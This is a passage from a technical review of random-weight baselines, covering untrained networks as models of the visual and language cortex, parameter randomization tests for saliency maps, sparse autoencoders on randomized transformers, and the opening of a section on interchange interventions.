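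The difference of 0.193 only approximates the training increment, because some architectures appear many times among the 162 models but only once among the untrained copies, and the main set includes one random network. These details are unlikely to explain a twofold gap. The choice of layer could matter more. The last layers of a deep random network tend to represent different images similarly, so an earlier layer might have given the untrained networks a higher score. Geiger and colleagues (2022) and Kazemian and colleagues (2024), whom AlKhamissi and colleagues cite, found high alignment between untrained convolutional networks and the visual areas that lead to IT.

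Untrained networks did worse still at predicting human judgments. People were shown three pictures and chose the one least like the others. The main set of models matched 43.8% of these choices and the untrained networks matched 35.2%, while guessing would match 33.3%. The untrained networks' advantage over chance was less than a fifth of the trained models' advantage.

### Face- and number-selective units

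Some neurons in IT respond more strongly to faces than to anything else, and neuroscientists disagree about whether this selectivity is innate. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for face-selective units in AlexNet with random weights. They used the untrained network as a model of a brain before visual experience, rather than as a control for learning in AlexNet.

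The test images were faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In the network's last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of 43,264 units responded more strongly to faces, at *p* < 0.001 uncorrected for multiple tests. An fMRI study found apparent activity in a dead salmon at the same threshold. However, chance would produce at most about 43 such units here, so multiple testing alone doesn't explain the result.

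The units also responded more to four new sets of faces than to non-face images, and less to faces with rearranged parts. Similar numbers of these units appeared across a wide range of random weight distributions. Baek and colleagues also found units selective for other objects, so the architecture doesn't seem to be specific to faces. They concluded that random connections may be enough to produce a primitive form of selectivity.

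The same group had reported face- and number-selective units in 2020 conference abstracts. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) used an AlexNet with randomly permuted weights as its "untrained" network. Permuting a trained network's weights destroys the learned filters but keeps the distribution of weight values, which training had shaped. The 2021 face study avoided this problem by drawing new weights. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* cites a report of number-selective units in untrained networks, but also evidence that such responses in deep networks are sensitive to more than number.

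In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) challenge the claim about faces. They counted a unit as selective only if its response to one category exceeded its response to every other category with a *t* value above 7, a far stricter test than *p* < 0.001. All 36 trained networks contained face-, body- and scene-selective units, but no unit met the criterion in any of the 20 untrained networks, which comprised five random draws of weights for each of four architectures. When they lowered the threshold to 3, some untrained networks had candidate units, but those units' selectivity did not consistently carry over to new images.

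The stricter threshold explains part of the disagreement, since weak selectivity could pass one test and fail the other. The failure on new images is more serious. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested the units on a separate set with new faces and new non-faces. The non-faces had to be new too, because a unit selected for its weak response to particular objects will keep responding weakly to them. The case for innate selectivity in random networks now looks doubtful, though a weak preference for face-like shapes remains possible.

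### Architecture or a lenient metric

Untrained networks may predict brain activity because their architecture computes something that the brain also computes, even before learning. Or the metric may be too lenient, because a regression with thousands of features can find almost any property of the stimulus that also affects the brain. The 2026 review *Linguistics and human brain* gives the example of a model that predicts brain activity during grammatical processing from surface statistics of the words, without analysing the grammar.

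A researcher can separate the two by fitting the regression on simple features first, then adding the network:

unique contribution = *R*²(simple features and network) − *R*²(simple features)

If an untrained network adds no predictive power beyond simpler features, its score is no evidence that its architecture is brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues found essentially no added predictive power in three language datasets. The differences between untrained architectures in Pasquiou and colleagues' study could still reflect how well each one records position or word rate. A recurrent network might do this especially well because it carries its state from word to word.

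Another test is to compare models trained on different material. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between model and brain representations are specific to models trained on human language. A lenient metric alone would not produce that pattern unless the other models also captured simple properties of the text less well. The result therefore supports the claim that learning language contributes to the correlations, although simpler features could still explain the scores of untrained networks.

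For IT, Mahner and colleagues offer evidence against the architectural reading. Untrained networks shared many dimensions with one another, so architecture and image statistics do produce common structure. But the amount of sharing was almost uncorrelated with how well untrained networks predicted IT (*r* = 0.06), whereas the correlation was strong among trained networks (*r* = 0.74). When nine models received further training to match human similarity judgments, their average IT score rose from 0.352 to 0.404. What a network learns therefore affects its score, and the metric is not so lenient that any network does equally well.

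The architectural explanation is most plausible for V1, where untrained networks can match brain activity better than trained ones even without a fitted regression. A bank of handcrafted edge filters would be a useful raw-input baseline there. If the filters matched V1 as well as an untrained convolutional network does, the network's score would show only that V1 responds to edges, which neuroscientists have known since the 1960s.

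## Randomizing weights to test saliency maps

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image mattered to a network's prediction. A radiologist might use one to check whether a network diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs or from a label in the corner of the X-ray. The map can help only if it depends on what that network has learned. Random weights can test whether the method that produces the map has this dependence, but they don't test the network itself.

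Most methods start from the gradient, which measures how much a class's score changes when a pixel changes slightly. The table's last column gives each method's result on the test described below.

| Method | How it scores pixels | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient itself | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Outline stays, signs change |
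| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU | Map hardly changes |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients | Map changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backprop | Map hardly changes |

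### The parameter randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the test. They computed a map with the trained network, gave the output layer random weights, computed the map again and measured how similar the two were:

similarity = ρ[*E*(*x*, θ), *E*(*x*, θ′)]

Here *E* is the saliency method, *x* the image, θ the trained weights, θ′ the partly or fully random weights, and ρ a measure of similarity. In the cascading version, they also randomized the next layer down and continued until the whole network was random. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others trained, which shows how much a map depends on each layer.

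Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 blocks, and also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly did, even with every weight random. Randomizing layers independently gave similar results. They concluded that the two guided methods cannot help with tasks that depend on what a model has learned, such as debugging it.

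With gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, but the signs of the scores changed almost immediately. A black pixel has a value of zero, so its product with any gradient is also zero. The product of an image and random gradients therefore still shows the image's outline, which a viewer could mistake for an explanation.

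### Why some maps look like edges

The maps that changed least resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and learns nothing. To explain the resemblance, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across the image, passes the responses through ReLUs and adds them up. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

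*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*₉*w*₉

where the *w*s are the filter's weights and each *a* is 1 if the ReLU at the corresponding position is active and 0 otherwise. In a uniform region, these ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient differs and the edge shows up in the map. This happens with random filters too. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply in deeper networks. They also cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backprop seems to partly reconstruct the input.

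### What a pass or a fail shows

If a saliency map is the same for every possible set of weights, it depends only on the image and the architecture, so it cannot explain anything the network learned in training. But researchers can test only some weights and images, and the maps they get are usually similar rather than identical. Similar maps count against a method only if a correct map would have changed, since two networks with different weights can rely on the same pixels.

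Passing the test shows much less than failing it, because a map that changes may still be wrong. A program that draws fresh random noise every time would pass easily. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the test necessary but not sufficient. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a complementary check by Kindermans and colleagues, which changes the model without changing its behaviour. The map should then stay the same, so the noise program would fail.

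A probe is scored against known labels, so a researcher can subtract the untrained network's score from the trained network's to measure how much training added. A saliency map usually has no known correct answer. The randomization test shows only whether the map changes when the weights are randomized, and the size of the change does not measure how good the original explanation was.

### The choice of similarity measure

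Adebayo and colleagues used several similarity measures, which sometimes gave conflicting results. Grad-CAM passed the test overall, but on SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch, its maps before and after randomization stayed as similar as those of the two methods that failed. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation between pixel rankings stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores but fell to zero when they kept the signs. Ignoring signs therefore makes the method look much less sensitive to the weights than it is.

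Recent studies report the same problem. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomization. But the overlap between the two maps' top 10% of image patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of a network changed the maps from one family of methods, but the change showed up only in SSIM.

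A more serious problem is that these measures reward noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to this factor in the formula for SSIM:

(2σ_*AB* + *C*)/(σ_*A*² + σ_*B*² + *C*)

where σ_*A*² and σ_*B*² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_*AB* is their covariance and *C* is a constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small if *C* is small. Noise therefore appears highly sensitive to the weights. Rank correlation and mean squared difference have the same weakness.

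Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage in this test. If the informative parts of the maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.6, a method without noise would score 0.6, but one whose maps are three-quarters noise by variance would score only 0.15, which looks like a better result. Noise may also affect comparisons between networks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that randomization changed maps more in ResNet-101 than in the smaller ResNet-18 for every method except Grad-CAM. This could reflect noisier gradients in ResNet-101 as easily as greater dependence on the weights.

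### The role of the task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that a good method can fail the randomization test because of the task. An MNIST image contains one digit on a blank background. If the maps for a trained and a random network both highlight the digit, they will look alike, but both may be correct. Many ImageNet photographs pose a similar problem because they show a single centred object.

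Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the addition. Guided Backprop highlighted the object relevant to each network's task. In another task, they paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted the relevant photograph, while the random network's map highlighted both.

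Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye and tested only the gradient and Guided Backprop. Even so, a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop is completely independent of the weights. These cases do not show that its maps are informative on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found that randomizing the weights had almost no effect. Both methods passed the test on the new tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld suggest that it may be too weak to choose between methods.

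### Trained layers that survive the cascade

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with an occlusion test, which blurs the patches a map scores highest and measures how far the network's prediction falls. Guided Backprop did better on the occlusion test than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, all of which had beaten it on randomization. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer, working back to the pixels, also did better than those three methods on the occlusion test.

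They attribute the conflict partly to the order of the cascade, which starts at the output and doesn't reach the lower layers until late. If a pixel has no effect on the output of those trained lower layers, it can't affect the random layers above them either, so a correct map should give it a low score both before and after randomization. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential after the layers above them are randomized. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into one unit through random weights, and every unit in the first group is at least ten times as active as any in the second. By their theorem, when the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's total is larger at most about 3% of the time.

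Residual connections cause a similar problem for independent randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map barely changed, as it should if the network still relies on the same pixels.

The cascade in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, shows why the order matters. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original map over 40 images of apple plants. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image.

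| Layers randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| And the next four | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| And the next four | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because its maps change little at the first two steps. Those steps are weak evidence because most of the network is still trained. Once the whole network is random, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differ by only 0.08. Grad-CAM changes sooner because the classifier determines how it weights the feature maps.

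The argument about surviving layers does not explain why Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed when every weight was random, though the choice of task might. The occlusion test is also imperfect, because blurring patches produces unnatural images and the results depend on how researchers alter the patches, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Five of the paper's six authors had helped to introduce LRP, so they had a stake in its reputation. Still, they make a sound recommendation to use the randomization test only to check whether randomization affects a map at all, and not to rank the methods that pass.

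### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first reversed the cascade so that it starts at the input, which made the maps change faster and narrowed the gaps between methods. Both orders end with a fully random network, so reversing the cascade affects only the intermediate steps.

Their Smooth version averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of each image before making the comparison. This made gradient-based methods look less sensitive to the weights, as expected if noise in their maps had exaggerated their sensitivity. But the largest gap between methods on ImageNet shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another.

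Their Efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It measures how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is random:

score = [*H*(random) − *H*(trained)] / *H*(trained)

*H* is the entropy of the map's values, sorted into 100 bins, and a higher score counts as better. The score doesn't reward noise for being unrelated to the original map, but it also ignores where the values are. If a map moved from a dog to the background but kept the same mix of values, it would score zero. Random noise ranked lower than under the original test, as it should, but it sometimes still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

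Hedström and colleagues then checked how reliable each test was, including whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and responded to large ones. Over 16 combinations of data, network and saliency methods, reliability averaged 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the Smooth version and 0.65 for the Efficient version, out of a maximum of 1. In every combination, one of the new versions scored highest, but on ImageNet the Efficient version's average was about the same as the original's.

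The Efficient version ranked Guided Backprop above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order from 2018. All ten saliency methods, including Guided Backprop, changed at least somewhat after randomization, so they all passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no. The test can therefore rule out a method that ignores the weights, but it is little help in choosing among common methods.

If the maps from trained and random networks are very similar, comparing them with the input can help explain why. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares the map from a trained weather-forecasting graph network with maps from five random copies, and compares all of these with the input data. If the trained and random maps resemble both each other and the input, the similarity probably comes from the input. Comparing maps with the input serves the same purpose as a raw-input baseline for a probe.

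## Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

To find out what a language model represents, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called latents. Researchers then test how well another language model can describe what activates each latent. Latents from a transformer with random weights can also score well on this test.

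### Training an SAE

SAEs rely on the idea of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. For example, three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction is 1, and its dot product with each of the others is −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. If two features are active, their dot products both fall to 0.5, so the scheme works best when features are rarely active together. Anthropic's toy model of superposition showed that small networks can learn such arrangements when the useful features are rarely active.

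An SAE tries to recover the separate features. It turns an activation vector *x* into latents *z*, then uses them to reconstruct *x*:

*z* = ReLU(*E x* + *b*)

*x̂* = *D z* + *c*

*E* is the encoder matrix, *D* the decoder matrix, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. There are usually many more latents than numbers in *x*, and each column of *D* is one latent's direction. Training needs no labels. It minimizes

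‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, which pushes most latents to zero. A common variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Some latents responded to Arabic script or DNA sequences, while single neurons often responded to mixtures of unrelated text.

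### Automated interpretability scores

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect, so researchers use language models to do it. One model, the explainer, reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict which of a set of new passages activate the latent. More accurate predictions give the latent a higher score.

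In the original method from 2023, the scorer predicted how active the latent was at every token, which takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues introduced two tasks in 2024 that need less. In detection, the scorer picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

These scores can vary widely between models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which applies the method to neurons, reports an accuracy (chance is 0.5) of 0.866 for a network designed to have few active neurons at a time and 0.565 to 0.667 for ordinary versions. But the score measures only how well a description predicts a latent's activity, not whether the model learned the feature or uses it.

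### Pythia models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the model's training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared five versions of each size.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
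|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step-0 checkpoint | As initialized | As initialized |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

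The second and third versions are norm-matched re-randomizations. In all three randomized versions, a given token has the same embedding every time it occurs, but in the noise control its embedding changes between occurrences, so the control's activations carry no information about the text.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the activations between layers, using 100 million tokens of web text. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and 32 latents could be active at once. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B both to write explanations of the latents and to score those explanations.

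In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained model and all three randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. Reconstruction quality was also much closer between the trained and randomized models than between either and the noise control. The two re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more than the step-0 checkpoint did, perhaps because their weights had the same scale as the trained model's.

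Heap and colleagues note that randomized versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low and that the gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as the models grew. They used five random seeds to measure uncertainty for Pythia-70M, but 100 latents from one SAE are a small sample for detecting modest differences in the larger models. The results rule out a large, consistent advantage for training in Pythia-6.9B, but not a small one.

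Different SAEs can also get similar scores. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions, and four latents active at once, reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE but had similar interpretability scores. But when Heap and colleagues severely undertrained SAEs, using one million tokens instead of a billion, the scores fell sharply in later layers.

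### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that many latents in the random models responded to a single token. To check this, they added up each latent's activation on every distinct token in its top examples, and calculated how evenly the total was spread:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

where *p*ᵢ is token *i*'s share of the total. A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

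In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not indicate that a feature is meaningful.

Entropy is more useful alongside the interpretability score. In randomized versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents that responded to more distinct tokens tended to have worse scores. The trained model also had latents with high entropy and high scores, which responded to many different tokens in a way that a description could predict. An average score doesn't distinguish these latents from single-token ones.

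However, a latent can have near-zero token entropy and still depend on the surrounding text. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one SAE that responded mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts, such as mathematical prose. A direct test of context dependence would be to put the same token in many contexts and measure how much the latent's activation changes.

### How random layers keep or create sparse structure

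Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for the random models' results, and both could be true. The input may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may add sparse structure.

The first is easy to show for a single linear layer. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of feature directions plus a little noise:

*x* = *D z* + noise

where the columns of *D* are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

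*W x* = (*W D*)*z* + *W* × noise

The same sparse *z* now multiplies a new set of directions, the columns of *W D*. An SAE can still be trained to find these directions, but this is harder if *W* shrinks or merges some of them.

To test the second explanation, Heap and colleagues created artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They also generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. They passed both through a random two-layer network with a ReLU and trained SAEs on the network's inputs and outputs.

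The SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the noise equally well, but the difference was small after both had passed through the random network. The random network seems to produce outputs that an SAE can reconstruct sparsely, almost regardless of the input. Pretrained word vectors and matching noise also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network, though this test used only one seed.

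Gaussian noise contains no concepts, so a good balance between reconstruction and sparsity is weak evidence that an SAE has found any. The toy model omits attention and residual connections, and Heap and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation matters more in transformers.

Neither explanation is enough to account for describable latents. The noise control scores near chance even though its layers are trained, while the fully re-randomized model scores well. The re-randomized model probably does better because each of its tokens keeps a fixed vector. Residual connections carry that vector through the layers, so an SAE can assign a latent to it.

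### Where trained models clearly win

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control on their one-layer transformer. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the result. Many latents each responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Other latents responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for these latents. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

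That conclusion came from inspecting the latents, although Heap and colleagues report that automated scores also separated the two models. The single-token latents match Heap and colleagues' findings in Pythia. The studies differ mainly in whether the remaining latents lowered the random model's score enough to separate the two models.

Model size may partly explain this. An SAE on Pythia-70M had about 33,000 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, while one on Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000. A larger SAE could give nearly every token its own latent. But on Pythia-160M, increasing the number of latents from about 12,000 to 98,000 made little difference to the results, so SAE size can't be the whole explanation. Token vectors also overlap less in a wider model, which may make them easier to separate.

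The difference between trained and random models also depends on the type of data. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on models of board games, and according to Heap and colleagues, these SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because rare words often correspond to specific concepts, so sparse structure and meaning coincide. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, and it depends on the positions of several pieces, which a model must work out from earlier moves.

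The choice of metric explains the results of *The Signs Were Always There*, where few of the 175 preset concepts were detectable in random models. The paper also searched without preset concepts and found none of a possible 200 features in random versions of Qwen and Gemma. In random Mistral it found one, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The same approach found tens or hundreds of thousands of concepts in trained models.

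The study defines a feature as a set of dimensions whose signs agree across different tokens for the same concept, and it does not train an SAE. In a fully random model, "Spain" and "Italy" have unrelated vectors, so their signs should rarely agree more than those of any other two words. An SAE can still give each word its own latent, and both latents can score well. Finding almost no shared concepts in random models is therefore compatible with high SAE scores on them. The study uses one seed per model, but the difference between trained and random models is so large that more seeds would be unlikely to reverse it.

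### Single-token latents as correct descriptions

A defender of SAEs could reply that single-token latents in a random transformer are not a failure. The network does keep tokens distinct, and a latent that responds to "papers" correctly describes part of its activity. Heap and colleagues themselves write that SAEs "might faithfully interpret this simple, inherent computation".

The reply is a convincing defence of the latents, because an SAE is meant to describe the activations it receives and should not produce latents for abstract concepts when the network has none. But the reply does not justify using the average score as evidence of learned concepts, since a latent for a token and a latent for an abstract concept can receive the same score.

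The written descriptions are harder to defend. One latent in a fully re-randomized Pythia-6.9B responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as a latent for people or entities with authority over something. In the version with trained embeddings, the explainer described a latent whose top examples all contained "small" as one for adjectives of size. A scorer could do well with the second description if the other passages rarely mention size. Adding passages with "large" or "tiny" would expose the error.

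Single-token latents in trained models need a similar check, because a small SAE can make a trained model look simpler than it is. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token latents in their smallest SAEs. In larger SAEs, a latent for the letter "P" split into several, which activated on "P" in different contexts and had different effects on the model's predictions.

A latent's effect on the model's output is separate evidence because the SAE isn't trained on the model's later computations. Bricken and colleagues had a language model predict, from a latent's description, which next tokens the latent made more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for descriptions of neurons and 50% for guessing. They also held single latents at high values and found that the generated text matched the descriptions. Latents from an untrained model would probably do poorly on both tests,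 even if they were easy to describe.

### Randomizing the SAE instead of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. This tests whether good scores show that the SAE has found the model's features, whereas Heap and colleagues tested whether they show that the model has learned any features. A partly random SAE still receives activations from a trained model, so its good scores are not evidence that the model learned nothing.

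They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and fixed, while the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and fixed, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

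The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Besides measuring reconstruction and interpretability, the researchers tested the SAEs on sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing fits a probe on the one latent that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment. In one example of causal editing, they replaced some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The table gives results for one type of SAE with about 160 latents active at a time.

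| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's main comparison, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability and the fully trained SAE scores 0.90. The corresponding scores are 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics cannot show that features are meaningful. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not a case against SAEs.

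"Match" is too strong, because neither baseline does as well as the trained SAE on both tasks. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per condition, the other comparisons don't establish equality.

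Causal editing also has a high floor, because an edit that changes nothing preserves every other fact and so can score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and was at chance on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Scores on layer 19 of Gemma were similarly close together. On Gemma's layer 12, where the test is more informative, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, which is much closer to the 0.5 floor than to the trained SAE's 0.72.

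The interpretability result depends on which part of the SAE is random. The score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to train, so their latents could become interpretable through training. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training the encoder therefore seems to matter a great deal for interpretability, even when the decoder's directions hardly change.

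The soft-frozen decoder could still learn partial matches to real features. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, which training can point almost anywhere. The vector could therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, but this rules out only close matches. Their case is stronger with the limit tightened to 0.95, where the perpendicular part can be only 0.31 and the decoder still scored 0.68 on causal editing and 0.64 on sparse probing.

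Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that a concept may be represented by a group of latents. They fitted probes on the best five latents instead of one, and describe the baselines as only marginally weaker. But on layer 19 of Gemma, a fully trained SAE reached 0.90 and its best baseline 0.83, so the baseline made about 70% more errors. This gap is better evidence for learned structure than the single-latent scores.

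An experiment with artificial data supports their criticism more firmly, because the true features are known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

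Recovering features in this test may be harder than in a real model, since 20 features are active at once in only 100 dimensions. But when all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. One of the other autoencoder types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while finding almost none of the features.

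## Random networks in causal and circuit analysis

Probes and SAEs show what researchers can read from a network's activations, but not whether the network uses that information. Causal methods test this by changing the activations and checking the effect on the output. One popular causal method can score close to 100% even on untrained networks, which have no useful behaviour to explain. This happens because researchers fit part of the method to the answers.

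### Swapping internal states

The method starts with a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and should output "yes" if the items match within both pairs or within neither. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but replaces an intermediate result with the one from another input, the source.

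| Run | Items | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | yes | no | no |
| Source | D E F F | no | yes | no |
| Base with the source's left result | A A B C | no (swapped in) | no | yes |

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. They run it on the source and record the activations that supposedly hold the left result. Then they run it on the base, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and run the later layers. The algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap, but the correct output for both original inputs is "no", so a network that solves the task can't match the prediction by repeating either of its earlier outputs.

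Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (all swaps)

Ideally this would cover every pair of inputs, but researchers usually take a random sample. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing is right about half the time.

### Alignment maps

A network may spread one variable over several neurons. For example, one neuron might hold *a* + *b* and another *a* − *b*. If the base has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the neurons' values are (1, 1). If the source has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, they are (1, −1). Moving only the source's *a* into the base should give (0, 0), but copying the first neuron gives (1, 1) and copying the second gives (1, −1). Half the neurons' sum is *a* and half their difference is *b*, so the researcher can instead compute *a* and *b*, replace the base's *a* with the source's,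 and convert back to neuron values.

Such a conversion, called an alignment map, turns a layer's activations *h* into equally many new numbers φ(*h*) and must be exactly reversible. The researcher assigns some of the new numbers to each variable in the algorithm, swaps those numbers, and applies the reverse map φ⁻¹ before the network continues.

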